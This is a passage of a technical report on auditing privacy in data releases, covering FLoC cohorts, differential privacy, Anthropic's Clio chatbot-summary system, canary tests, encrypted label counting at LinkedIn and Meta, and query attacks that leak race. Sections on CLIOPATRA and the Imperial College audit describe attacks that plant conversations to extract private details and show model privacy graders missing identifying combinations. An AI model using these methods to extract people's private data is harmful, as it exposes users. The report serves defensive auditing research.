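Adding enough noise to protect FLoC's users would have made the cohorts nearly useless. The browser could have reported the true cohort with some probability and otherwise picked one of the others at random. For ε = 1 and 33,872 cohorts, it could have reported the true cohort only about once in 12,500 times. With eight cohorts, it could have done so 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance, and an advertiser might still have learned something about a large audience from those reports.

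An auditor with query access can check a claimed epsilon without labels by running two inputs many times and comparing how often each output appears. If one input produces a certain output 30% of the time and the other 10%, epsilon is at least ln 3, or about 1.1, apart from sampling error. The auditor can try only some pairs of inputs, so the test can disprove a claim but not confirm it. For Topics, the auditor would have had to query the browser from many websites, because it returned the same answer to a given site all week.

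### Why a useful release must reveal something else

Some researchers hoped to avoid this much noise by designing embeddings that reveal only what the recipient needs, an idea called least-privilege learning. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) defines this idea precisely and proves that it is usually impossible.

No embedding can meet the strictest form of the goal, which is to help with the recipient's task without helping anyone guess any other attribute. If the task is to tell whether the person in a photograph is smiling, for example, an embedding that helps with it will also help someone guess attributes that are almost the same as smiling.

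Stadler and colleagues therefore allow whatever the answer to the task reveals by itself, which they call fundamental leakage. In their collection of photographs of faces, for example, those that people had labelled "attractive" were less likely to show men, so the label alone helps someone guess gender. In the terms of the previous section, this is imputation from permitted information. The remaining goal is to have no conditional leakage for any attribute. If Y is the answer to the task and E the embedding, then for every attribute S,

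Pr(correct guess of S from E and Y) ÷ Pr(correct guess of S from Y) ≤ 2^γ,

where γ = 0 would mean that the embedding reveals nothing extra.

The researchers measure usefulness in the same way. If half of the photographs show a smile and the embedding raises the accuracy of the best guess from 50% to 80%, correct guesses become 1.6 times as frequent. By the theorem, γ must then be at least log₂ 1.6, or about 0.68. This means that for some attributes, someone who already knows whether the person is smiling can guess correctly at least about 1.6 times as often with the embedding as without it.

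The proof requires every label to be possible for every input. This is plausible if people disagree about the labels or sometimes make mistakes. Two photographs might both have the label "smiling", though one shows a broad grin and the other a faint smile that half of viewers would miss. An embedding that is useful for predicting the label will tend to separate the two photographs, so it reveals how broad the smile is even to someone who knows the label.

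If a fixed rule determines the answer from the input, the theorem doesn't apply. The custodian can then release the answer alone, which is useful and reveals nothing beyond itself.

The theorem does not identify which attribute leaks, and that attribute may be contrived. Suppose there are only two kinds of photograph, equally common, and the label is wrong once in a million times. The condition still holds, so an embedding that reveals exactly which kind a photograph is must have a γ of almost 1. But the attribute that proves this could be one that few people would worry about, such as one guessed correctly once in a million times from the label and twice in a million with the embedding.

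The experiments are more troubling because ordinary attributes leaked. Stadler and colleagues used 13,143 photographs and 12 attributes, and trained models to predict one attribute at a time. They then trained an attacker on labelled photographs to guess the others. For every task, the embedding improved the attacker's guesses of at least one other attribute, beyond what the task label revealed, by a larger factor than it improved predictions for the task itself. For instance, a model trained to detect smiles helped the attacker guess whether a person was white. When the researchers trained the models to hide whichever attribute had leaked most, another leaked instead.

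Local differential privacy does achieve the goal for every attribute, but the theorem shows that it restricts the intended task just as much. If noise limits the improvement in guessing any attribute to a factor of 1.5, the same limit applies to the intended task. A custodian who wants a more useful embedding has to decide which attributes matter most, and the auditor has to go back to testing for those specific attributes.

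### Noise added only in training

Companies often use differential privacy elsewhere, to protect the people whose records go into a trained model or a published total. The result must then be almost equally likely under any two datasets that differ by one person's record. Dick and colleagues used this form of privacy, with an epsilon of ln 3 (about 1.1), to publish statistics on the topics of more than 100 million Chrome users. The noise hid whether any one user was in the statistics, but it did not change the topics that the user's browser gave to websites.

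Suppose a server adds noise in this way while it computes the cohort boundaries. Removing any one user would hardly move the boundaries, so epsilon might be as low as 0.1. But once the boundaries are fixed, each browser looks up its own cohort without noise. If the boundaries separate people who read about diabetes from people who don't, the cohort number reveals who reads about diabetes. One browsing history always leads to cohort 43A7 and another never does, so no finite epsilon bounds what a person's own cohort reveals.

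The same is true of an embedding model that a hospital trains with noise and then runs on new patients' X-rays. An auditor told that a system is differentially private should therefore ask which output has the noise and whose data the noise protects. If the custodian releases only totals or summaries of many people's records, such as the conversation summaries in the next section, the relevant protection is noise in those releases.

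### Auditing a promise of label privacy

Coding mistakes can break a differential privacy guarantee, so auditors also test trained models. Most of these tests require changing the training data, for example by adding made-up records. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that requires no changes to the training data.

A label is the answer a model learns to predict, such as whether a person clicked on an advertisement. If the label is sensitive, the custodian can train the model so that changing one person's label has little effect on it. The researchers set up a game to check this.

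1. The custodian trains the model on the true labels as usual.
2. A second model, trained on other data, looks at each person's remaining details and draws a plausible label at random from its predictions.
3. For each person, a coin toss decides whether the attacker sees the true label or the invented one.
4. The attacker uses the trained model to guess which it is, and can skip people when unsure.

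An attacker without access to the trained model would be right half the time. If the model has memorised people's labels, it will tend to be more confident in the true ones, so an attacker with access will do better. Being right 73% of the time over many guesses would suggest an epsilon of at least about 1, because e/(1 + e) = 0.73.

Whoever runs the game needs every participant's true label, to show some labels to the attacker and to score the guesses. The second model also needs labelled training data from a similar population, though it can be an earlier version of the same model. Kalemaj and colleagues at Meta say that third parties could run the test because it doesn't require control over training. But an auditor without the labels would have to ask the custodian to share them or run the test.

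The invented labels must also be realistic. If 3% of people click on an advertisement but the second model's labels show clicks for 10%, an attacker can guess that most of the clicks are invented without using the trained model, and the audit would overstate the leak. The researchers can correct for this if they know how far the distribution of invented labels is from the true one, but that is hard to measure. In their main experiments, they assumed that an attacker could not tell the two distributions apart.

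They tested several training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of objects and animals, and on advertising data from the company Criteo. The table shows the range of epsilons they measured.

| Promised epsilon | Measured, photographs | Measured, advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | 2.1–2.5 | 1.3–1.6 |
| 10 (photographs) or 8 (advertisements) | 1.9–2.2 | 1.3–1.5 |
| 1 | 0.4–0.9 | 0.3–0.6 |

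No measured epsilon exceeded the promised value. However, models with no protection scored only slightly higher than those with a weak guarantee. A measured epsilon is only a lower limit, since a better attacker might achieve a higher value. If a custodian promised an epsilon of 1 and the audit measured 2, that would be good evidence of a fault, provided the invented labels were realistic. A measurement of 2 would show very little if the promised epsilon were 10.

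Even a perfect result would apply only to the people in the training data, since the model can still use general patterns to predict the same fact about someone new.

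## Planted records and attempts to re-identify people

An auditor who has no labels for real people can plant a canary among the real records. A canary is a made-up record with a known secret, such as an email address that exists nowhere else. The custodian then produces the release as usual, and the auditor checks whether the release reveals the secret. The auditor can also give the finished release to skilled outsiders and see what they can learn from it about real people. Neither approach requires a list of who has the sensitive attribute, though the custodian may have to check the outsiders' guesses against the raw data.

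Both approaches work on written text, which the formulas in earlier sections handle badly. This matters because several AI companies now publish summaries of what people discuss with chatbots, and the original conversations can include details about illnesses, legal trouble and business plans.

### How Clio turns conversations into summaries

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude, without having staff read the conversations. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026). It computes embeddings and sorts conversations into clusters, but outsiders see only a short description of each cluster and the number of conversations in it, not the embeddings or the cluster assignments.

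First, a model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done, with instructions to leave out private details. Another model converts each answer into an embedding, and a standard algorithm groups similar embeddings into clusters. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or separate accounts. A larger model then reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again with instructions to omit private information. Finally, a model grades each description for privacy, and the system removes those that fail.

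Conversations lose detail on the way to a cluster title. In one example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a user wanted a caption for a video about why local businesses should use video marketing. The model's answer still mentioned small businesses, but the cluster's title referred only to writing social media captions on diverse topics.

These protections apply to research. When Anthropic uses the system to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum sizes and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts.

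### Testing with a model as the grader

Tamkin and colleagues measured privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. Text that could single out a person gets a 1, and text that could identify a particular organisation or small community gets a 2. Text that narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people gets a 3, which the researchers consider acceptable.

A model graded a sample of 5,000 conversations at each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations got a 1 or 2, as did about 1.5% of the answers from the first step. Almost all of the cluster descriptions got a 5, and the lowest grade was a 4.

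That is a large improvement, but 5,000 conversations produce few clusters. There would be about 50 at 100 conversations per cluster, the size Tamkin and colleagues assume in their cost estimates. If none of those 50 had a private description, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

The grader could also be wrong, so the researchers tested it on 1,237 descriptions. Of these, 607 came from real clusters and contained nothing private. The other 630 were similar, but the researchers had added fictional private details, such as names, addresses and financial information. The grader classified 98% of the descriptions correctly, which leaves about 25 errors. If every error was a failure to flag private details, the grader missed about 4% of the 630 descriptions that contained them.

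A grader that scores well on inserted names and addresses may still miss combinations of ordinary facts that identify someone. An age, a symptom and an unusual job might together point to one person, although none of them is an identifier. If models with the same blind spot write the descriptions, filter them and measure the result, all three steps can miss the same leak. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures may be correlated across stages.

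Clio's developers could test accuracy better than privacy because they generated 19,476 conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic. A canary, or planted record, gives a privacy test the same kind of known answer.

### CanaryBench

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 short conversations on 24 topics and gave each a 60% chance of containing a canary. The canaries were invented email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and unique phrases. Mehta's program clustered the conversations by the words in them and described each cluster by quoting typical examples. It then searched the descriptions for exact copies of the canaries.

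Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 (96%) leaked at least one, but only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries (2.8%) leaked. The rates differ because each cluster held about 35 canaries, and a description that quotes a few conversations exposes only the people it quotes. The first rate measures how likely a description is to expose somebody, and the second how likely it is to expose a given person.

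The cluster figure depends heavily on how many canaries the auditor plants. If a description quotes two conversations and 60% of conversations contain a secret, it has an 84% chance of revealing at least one. If only 10% do, the chance is 19%. Ten percent is roughly the share of conversations that Tamkin and colleagues found to be private in real data.

Mehta then added two defences. The program published only clusters with at least 25 conversations, and it deleted anything in the descriptions that matched a pattern for an email address, phone number or similar string. No canaries leaked. The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32, but the missing clusters were small and had contained only about 7% of the canaries.

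Mehta did not test the defences separately, but the figures suggest that the deletions prevented nearly all the leaks. All 32 remaining clusters contained canaries. If they were the same clusters as before, at least 30 of them had leaked without the defences, since only two clusters with canaries had not leaked. The minimum cluster size is also a less likely explanation because it does little to stop a description from quoting someone.

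The deletion patterns also included some for strings that looked like the canaries, so the result shows that the filter catches secrets whose format is known in advance. Mehta notes that it would miss a person the text describes but doesn't name, such as a developer from a certain town who wrote about their start-up on a certain date.

CanaryBench does not measure how much Clio leaks, because Clio's models write descriptions in their own words. To test Clio, an auditor would have to plant canaries in a real run and search for paraphrases as well as exact copies. A canary for a health attribute could be an invented patient with a distinctive age, job and illness. The auditor could run Clio with and without this patient and check whether a reader of the descriptions can tell the runs apart.

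### The audit at Imperial College London

In 2026, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of Claude users. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The groups received only cluster descriptions and counts, which Anthropic also planned to publish. Anthropic's staff read every description first and removed or edited about 2% to 3% of the clusters in each study, including some that described ways around Claude's safeguards.

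Anthropic then asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to attack the release. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the testers received the clusters and a document defining which outcomes counted as privacy harms. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more offered if needed. They did not re-identify anyone or find any other violation.

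The testers did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the cluster's description contained wording distinctive of that software. Anthropic did not count this as a violation, since the testers could not connect the project's use to any person, small group or organisation. The link still shows that distinctive wording from conversations can pass through every step of the system if enough users share it. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, make the descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and try the testers' method itself on future releases.

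A failed attempt shows only that the release contained nothing this team could easily exploit with these resources. If one description could identify somebody, and a team like this had a 50% chance of noticing it in two weeks, half of such audits would still find nothing. A later attacker may have more time and a particular victim in mind. Anthropic itself says the right budget for an attacker depends on how capable and expensive AI models are, and both will change while the data stay public.

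An auditor can plant descriptions of invented people in the material to estimate a team's chance of re-identifying someone. If the team identifies nine out of ten, its failure to identify any real person is fairly good evidence that real people are hard to identify from the material, but that evidence is weak if the team identifies only two. Anthropic does not report running this check.

### What the threat model leaves out

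A threat model describes what attackers want, know and can do. Anthropic based its threat model on draft anonymisation guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. By Anthropic's summary, data is anonymous only if it meets three criteria: no combination of attributes in the data is unique to one person, nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere, and nobody can draw a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual from it.

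The imagined attacker is based on guidance from the UK's privacy regulator, which describes a competent, motivated person who will use any public source. Anthropic also assumes that the attacker has access to the best AI models and knows exactly how the system works. The attacker succeeds by linking an identifiable person to a conversation or by learning a sensitive fact about them, a fact about a small group such as one local congregation, or an organisation's secret plans. The attacker can sometimes succeed without narrowing the candidates to one person. Anthropic considers it much worse to narrow a cluster about ending a relationship to 20 real people than to narrow a cluster about swimming to 20.

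Working out a number the system has suppressed does not count as a harm in itself. For example, if a cluster has 100 conversations, and the published figures show low frustration in 70 and medium in 29, the remaining one must have shown high frustration. Learning about a large group of anonymous users, such as that some of them are looking for jobs, does not count either. Anthropic argues that nobody can show that a given person is among them, and that hiding such patterns would make the research useless.

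Anthropic revised the threat model after the audit, so the published text is not exactly the one the testers received. The audit and the threat model both concern outsiders who only read what Anthropic publishes. Anthropic considered people who might plant conversations or design a study to expose another user, but judged neither to be a serious risk.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that an active attacker could extract private medical details from some invented conversations in a copy of Clio that the researchers ran themselves. They do not believe the audit rules out such an attack on the real system. In their view, Anthropic's programme gives outside researchers, or people those researchers know, the means and a motive to tamper with the data. Clio's privacy would then depend mainly on how hard it is to insert large numbers of conversations into Claude,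 which malicious actors reportedly already do. They argue that an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than currently seems practical.

Anthropic discounts the risk mostly for practical reasons. It announces the dates of a study only afterwards, so an outsider would not know when to plant conversations or what the research question would be. The planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic, form a large enough cluster, and get past automated and human review. The researchers never see conversations or run the system themselves, and Anthropic reviews their designs and tests each one on WildChat first.

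The two sides disagree most about someone who can do both things. Anthropic's point about not knowing the question applies to a stranger, but not to the researcher who wrote the question or a friend of that researcher. The other obstacles would remain and sound substantial, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how often an attack would get past them. It could measure this by attacking its own system with invented victims, and the testers at Imperial could have taken part. Until someone runs that test, the audit is evidence only about attackers who read the release.

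Annamalai and colleagues also had models grade the privacy of 163 cluster descriptions from which the researchers had extracted a disease. Using Clio's scale, the models flagged none as a violation and gave more than half of them the top mark of 5. In their explanations, the models noted that the descriptions contained no names or locations, and treated age and gender as ordinary demographic information. A test with inserted names and addresses would tend to miss this weakness.

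### Urania: noise instead of a grader

As an alternative, *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, 2025) uses differential privacy to limit how much any one conversation can affect the published descriptions. It doesn't rely on a model to recognise private information.

Urania adds noise when it chooses cluster centres and again when it counts the conversations in each cluster. It skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. In each remaining cluster, a model labels a sample of conversations with up to five keywords each, chosen from a list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and gives only the keywords with the highest noisy counts to the model that writes the description. That model never receives the conversations, so the guarantee does not depend on whether it leaves out private details.

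The privacy protection reduces detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on the same public conversations, then measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found. Each total below is the sum of the epsilons from every step.

| Total epsilon | Topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

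The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strictest, and the descriptions became vaguer. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, for example, the simplified Clio put the conversation in a cluster about Russian language support, while Urania put it in one about AI applications and open-source technology. Even an epsilon of 5 is a weak guarantee, since it allows one conversation to make an output about 150 times as likely.

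Models that compared the two systems' descriptions nevertheless chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect that people would notice the missing detail more than the models did. When a model scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, later tested how well an AI agent could answer specific questions about WildChat using only the output of Urania or of SHIP, which is also differentially private. The agent got 6% to 7% right with Urania's output and 53% to 63% right with SHIP's. The comparison favours SHIP, which starts from the questions analysts want to ask and builds a table of the relevant categories. But the result suggests that much of Urania's loss of usefulness comes from its design and not from differential privacy itself.

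The benefit is harder to measure. Liu and colleagues planted one sensitive medical conversation in half of 200 small runs, then tried to identify those runs by how closely any description resembled the conversation. The AUROC was 0.58 for the simplified Clio and 0.53 for Urania, where guessing gives 0.5. At this sample size, the standard error is about 0.04, so the difference between the systems could easily be chance. The researchers describe the attack as simple. The main argument for Urania is therefore its mathematical guarantee, which also covers untried attacks.

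That guarantee can be much stronger on a large dataset, because the same noise affects large clusters less. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to create or edit images. They published roughly 800 clusters with a total epsilon of at most 0.04, so including one conversation could change the probability of any result by at most about 4%.

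This guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for someone who has many. A person with 100 conversations in the data could have a combined epsilon of up to 4, which allows their data to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 55. Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users as an open problem.

### Why canaries miss patterns in groups

A canary tests whether one record's secret can reach the release, but it cannot show whether a sensitive attribute is more common in some groups than in others, because that depends on the real people in the data.

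Suppose a company publishes a table of chatbot topics by language. Overall, 2% of conversations are about addiction treatment, but 10% of those in Icelandic are. An auditor who planted a unique email address in an Icelandic conversation would not find it in the table and would report no leak. Yet someone who knows that a colleague uses the chatbot in Icelandic should now put the chance that any one of the colleague's conversations was about addiction treatment at 10% instead of 2%.

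Differential privacy would leave this pattern in place too. Tucker-Ray and colleagues publish similar comparisons by country. They found that 28.4% of conversations from Somalia included requests to change the lighting in an image, the highest share of any country they ranked. This finding is harmless, but the same method would reveal national differences if applied to a question about health.

FLoC gave websites a visitor's cohort, but a reader of Clio's or Urania's output has to learn from another source that a person belongs to the group. This makes Anthropic's decision to exclude large groups more reasonable than it would be for cohorts. Smaller communities are more exposed, and Tamkin and colleagues list harm to specific communities among Clio's remaining risks. Anthropic says researchers should address that risk when they design and approve a study.

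Planting more canaries would not solve the problem. An auditor could add 1,000 invented Icelandic conversations, half of them about addiction, and check whether the system puts the two halves in separate clusters. This would show whether the system can separate them, but the auditor would have chosen the 50% share. Someone has to compare the clusters with real labels to find out how closely the attribute follows them among real users.

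## Letting another party hold the labels

Another organization often holds labels for real people. A health insurer knows which of its customers have diabetes, for example, and a browser maker may know its users' cohort numbers. Neither could easily give its file to the other or to an auditor. But with the right kind of encryption, the two can count the diabetics in each cohort without seeing each other's records. The auditor gets the same table as a direct count would give, plus some noise, and doesn't need a proxy.

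### Counting under encryption

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol of this kind that combines two types of encryption. LinkedIn uses it to compare how its software treats racial groups.

With the first method, two parties each scramble a number with their own secret key, and the result is the same whoever goes first. Suppose an email address becomes the number 5, and scrambling means raising it to a secret power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 23. The insurer's power is 3 and the browser maker's is 7. If the insurer goes first, 5 becomes 10 and then 14. If the browser maker goes first, 5 becomes 17 and then 14. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work backwards to the original.

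The second, additive homomorphic encryption, lets someone add numbers without being able to read them. Anyone with encrypted copies of 1, 0 and 1 can compute an encrypted 2, but only the owner of the key can decrypt it.

Adapted to cohorts, the protocol has seven steps.

1. The browser maker scrambles each user's email address and encrypts the cohort number next to it. It sends this list to the insurer.
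2. The insurer scrambles the addresses again with its own key, shuffles the rows and returns them. Because of the shuffle, the browser maker can't identify people by their position in the list.
3. The insurer scrambles its own customers' addresses and puts an encrypted 1 next to each diabetic and an encrypted 0 next to everyone else. It sends this second list to the browser maker.
4. The browser maker scrambles the addresses on the second list again. Anyone on both lists now has the same code on each, so the browser maker can join the lists. It then deletes the codes.
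5. The browser maker decrypts the cohort numbers, which no longer have addresses attached, and adds up the encrypted 1s and 0s in each cohort.
6. It adds random noise to each encrypted total and sends the totals to the insurer, with the number of matched people in each cohort.
7. The insurer decrypts the totals, adds noise of its own and gives the results to the auditor.

Both parties add noise because each can subtract the noise it added itself.

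LinkedIn reverses the roles, so the team with the race data adds up the other team's encrypted values. With many cohorts, this would require a lot of data because each person would need a separate encrypted 0 or 1 for every cohort. At LinkedIn's key length, FLoC's 33,872 cohorts would take about 17 megabytes per person.

### How noise affects small cohorts

Suppose each party's noise gives differential privacy with a chosen ε. Changing one person's diagnosis changes one cohort's total by 1, so if the parties use Laplace noise, a standard choice, their combined noise has a standard deviation of 2/ε people. The table shows how far this noise moves a cohort's estimated share of diabetics, and compares it with chance variation when 13% of the population has diabetes.

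| Matched people in the cohort | Chance variation | Noise, ε = 1 | Noise, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.5 points | 10 points | 100 points |
| 120 | 3.1 points | 1.7 points | 17 points |
| 2,000 | 0.75 points | 0.1 points | 1 point |

In a cohort of 20 matched people, a true count of 5 diabetics could easily come out as 3 or 7, and the stricter setting makes the count meaningless. In a cohort of 2,000, the noise hardly matters at ε = 1.

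The middle row may be the most realistic, because about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race, and 6% of a 2,000-person cohort is 120 people. Chance and noise together would then give a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the auditor applied Google's ten-point limit to 33,872 such cohorts, roughly 100 would fail even if none leaked the attribute.

Epsilon adds up here too, so weekly counts at ε = 1 could total ε = 52 over a year for someone included in every count.

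### LinkedIn's system

LinkedIn uses its protocol to check whether its ranking software treats racial groups equally, not to look for leaks. One team holds the race data, and the team whose product is being tested holds the rankings and outcomes. The 6% of members who gave their race are too few and self-selected, so LinkedIn estimates race for the rest from surnames and postcodes, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

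LinkedIn adds noise to the self-reported labels instead of the totals. Each label has a 5.3% chance of changing to one of the other five categories, which corresponds to an epsilon of 4.5. This is weak protection by itself, because seeing a person's noisy label can shift the odds about their true category by a factor of up to 90. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge this and say the system also relies on encryption, minimum group sizes, and deleting individual records and keys after each run.

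LinkedIn rejected a simpler design because it would have stored the altered labels permanently, leaving some members with a false race on file (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*).

Osoba and colleagues report two results from the live system. For software that ranks members, LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group, because the test needed many neighbouring pairs from different groups. LinkedIn found no sign that the software ranked this group unfairly in the top six positions. For software that recommends items, the confidence intervals for ranking quality overlapped for all racial groups.

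These results are reassuring, but the tests are not very sensitive. Two 95% intervals of equal width can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. The intervals also don't account for errors in BISG, and the system uses the weighted estimator, which misses differences between neighbours of different races. In the second test, every group's ranking quality was below 80% of that for all users. The researchers think this is probably because they had to exclude people outside the United States and in some US states with their own privacy laws.

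The encryption seems to work well. On invented data with known answers, the encrypted calculation was accurate to within 0.0003. But testing and debugging the system cost at least ten times as much as for comparable software run by one party.

The system was in production in June 2026. The protocol limits what employees can learn about members, but both teams work for LinkedIn, so an outsider still has to trust LinkedIn for both halves of the data.

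### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb introduced Project Lighthouse in 2020 to measure whether hosts accept bookings equally often from guests of different perceived races. According to Badrinarayanan and colleagues, an outside research partner estimates guests' race and exchanges encrypted data with Airbnb. Perceived race suits that question because hosts react to what they perceive, but a leak test would usually need self-reported race.

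Lighthouse protects its tables with k-anonymity and p-sensitivity instead of adding noise. Under p-sensitivity, each group of records that look alike must contain at least p different values of the sensitive attribute. With p = 2, this rules out groups in which everyone has the same race, but a group of 100 records could still include 99 from people of one race.

### Meta's system and its outside reviewer

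Meta's Variance Reduction System measures racial skew in the audiences of individual ads and tries to reduce it. The system resulted from Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department. Meta launched it for housing ads in January 2023, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), and later extended it to job and credit ads.

The system compares each group's share of an ad's views with its share of all ad views among people eligible to see the ad. Imana and colleagues give the formula:

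variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |share of eligible views − share of actual views|.

If men account for 50% of the eligible views and 40% of the actual ones, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Li and colleagues' t-closeness uses the same distance when all values of an attribute count as equally far apart. The variance therefore also measures how much an ad's audience leaks about its members' race or sex. When the variance is too high, Meta changes the advertiser's bids to show the ad to more people from the under-represented group. Meta uses BISG to estimate race.

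For housing ads with at least 300 views, the settlement required a racial variance of at most 0.1 in 80.1% of ads and at most 0.05 in 56.8%. Up to a fifth of ads could therefore exceed 0.1, Google's old limit for cohorts. Each ad also counted equally, whether it had a thousand views or a million.

Meta proposed and paid the outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. In its third report, Guidehouse found that 81.3% of these ads met the first limit and 58.8% met the second, the same figures Meta had reported. The match shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, because Guidehouse applied the same formula to totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse had no individual-level data to check those totals against. It created a synthetic dataset to supplement its analysis.

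Meta also adds noise to the totals. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta did not disclose the epsilon, even to Guidehouse, so a reviewer who found a discrepancy could not tell whether the noise caused it.

The Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms* lists five Guidehouse reports up to the end of 2024. In the fifth, Guidehouse concluded that Meta had met its targets from May to August 2024. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, described the system as still in use for housing, job and credit ads in July 2025. When the Justice Department announced the targets, it said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

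### How an audit can leak the attribute

The answers to an audit can reveal a person's sensitive attribute. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2023) considers a company whose developers can't see race but can ask a compliance team for the gap in approval rates between two racial groups.

Suppose one group has 900 people and the other has 100, and a developer submits a model that approves only one person. The gap in approval rates is 1/900 in favour of the larger group if that person belongs to it, and 1/100 in favour of the smaller group otherwise, so a single query reveals the person's race. A model like this would look suspicious, but the developer could instead submit two ordinary models that differ only in their decision about that person, and subtract one gap from the other.

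A custodian could do the same with cohorts by running the count twice and moving one user into cohort 43A7 the second time. If the exact number of diabetics in the cohort rises from 500 to 501, that user has diabetes. A minimum cohort size of 2,000 would not prevent this.

With enough queries, the developer can find out everyone's race. Each answer is an equation with one unknown per person, so n different queries are generally enough for n people. If one group is small, far fewer will do, because the developer can look for the smallest group consistent with the answers. Hamman and colleagues prove that the number needed grows in proportion to

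N × log(n/N),

where N is the size of the smaller group. In a test on US census data in which about 10% of people were Black, 40 queries revealed the race of all 100 people, and 400 queries revealed that of all 1,000.

Hamman and colleagues add noise to each answer. The simplest method scales the noise to the largest effect one person could have in any dataset, which is large because one person in a group of two can change the group's approval rate by 50 percentage points. They instead use smooth sensitivity, which starts from the effect one person has in the actual dataset and gives less weight to other datasets the more they differ from it. For a single query with groups of 900 and 100 and ε = 1, their formula implies that half of the answers would be off by more than 6.7 percentage points, compared with 35 points for the simplest method.

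Answering more queries requires more noise. With 100 people, 40 queries and ε = 10, the paper reports that the attack did no better than guessing and that the average error was 0.012. That error is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, which gives noise of around 9 in this case, when the gap can't exceed 1. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the method can answer many queries both privately and accurately.

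Noisy counts, as in the cohort protocol, are usually better than noisy gaps because one person changes a count by 1, however small the group, and the auditor can calculate the rates afterwards. The auditor should also set a total epsilon in advance and refuse further runs once the custodian has used it up.

### What the law allows

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars lenders from collecting race outside mortgage lending, as Xin and colleagues explain. It exempts self-tests, but only those a lender designs to check its own compliance with the Act. A test of whether a release reveals race to outsiders would probably not qualify. It is also unclear whether a lender would be collecting race if it took part in an encrypted count but never saw anyone's race. These limits apply to lenders, so they don't prevent a browser maker or a social network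 from asking about race.

European Union law restricts the use of sensitive data more tightly and depends less on who holds it. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the use of data on race, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act also lets providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.

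In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It would extend the permission to other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use them as well as those that build them. It would also delay the rules for high-risk systems, so an auditor needs to check which version applies when running the test.

Neither Article 10(5) nor the proposed extension mentions tests for privacy leaks. An auditor could argue that a leak test uses the same calculation as a bias test, because a table of cohorts by race also shows whether the system satisfies demographic parity. But the permission depends on the purpose, and a test that only measures what outsiders can infer is not obviously about bias. Most advertising cohorts would also fall outside the high-risk category, though targeted job advertising is in it. It is safer to get explicit consent from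 the people whose labels the test uses.

Article 10(5) also forbids providers from passing the sensitive data to other parties. It is an open question whether this covers encrypted labels that the recipient can't read, and the cohort protocol depends on the answer.

### Who provides the labels

Consent brings back the problem of volunteers. Suppose 13% of a cohort has diabetes, the same as the population, and 6% of people normally agree to share their diagnosis, whether or not they have diabetes. If 12% of the diabetics in this cohort agree, perhaps because a patients' website encouraged them to, 23% of its labelled members will be diabetic. The encrypted count would show a false excess of ten percentage points.

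LinkedIn's figures suggest that volunteers can differ a lot from other people. About 35% of the white members who reported their race held senior jobs, compared with an estimated 23% of white members in a broader sample. The second figure relies on BISG, so part of the difference may come from the method. An insurer's records avoid this self-selection but cover only its own customers.

The auditor also has to trust the label holder. Because the labels are encrypted, only the label holder can check whether they are accurate. Encryption offers no protection if the label holder and the custodian work together, since they could combine their files. A label holder with no commercial ties to the custodian, such as a census office, is therefore preferable.

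### When the custodian submits something else

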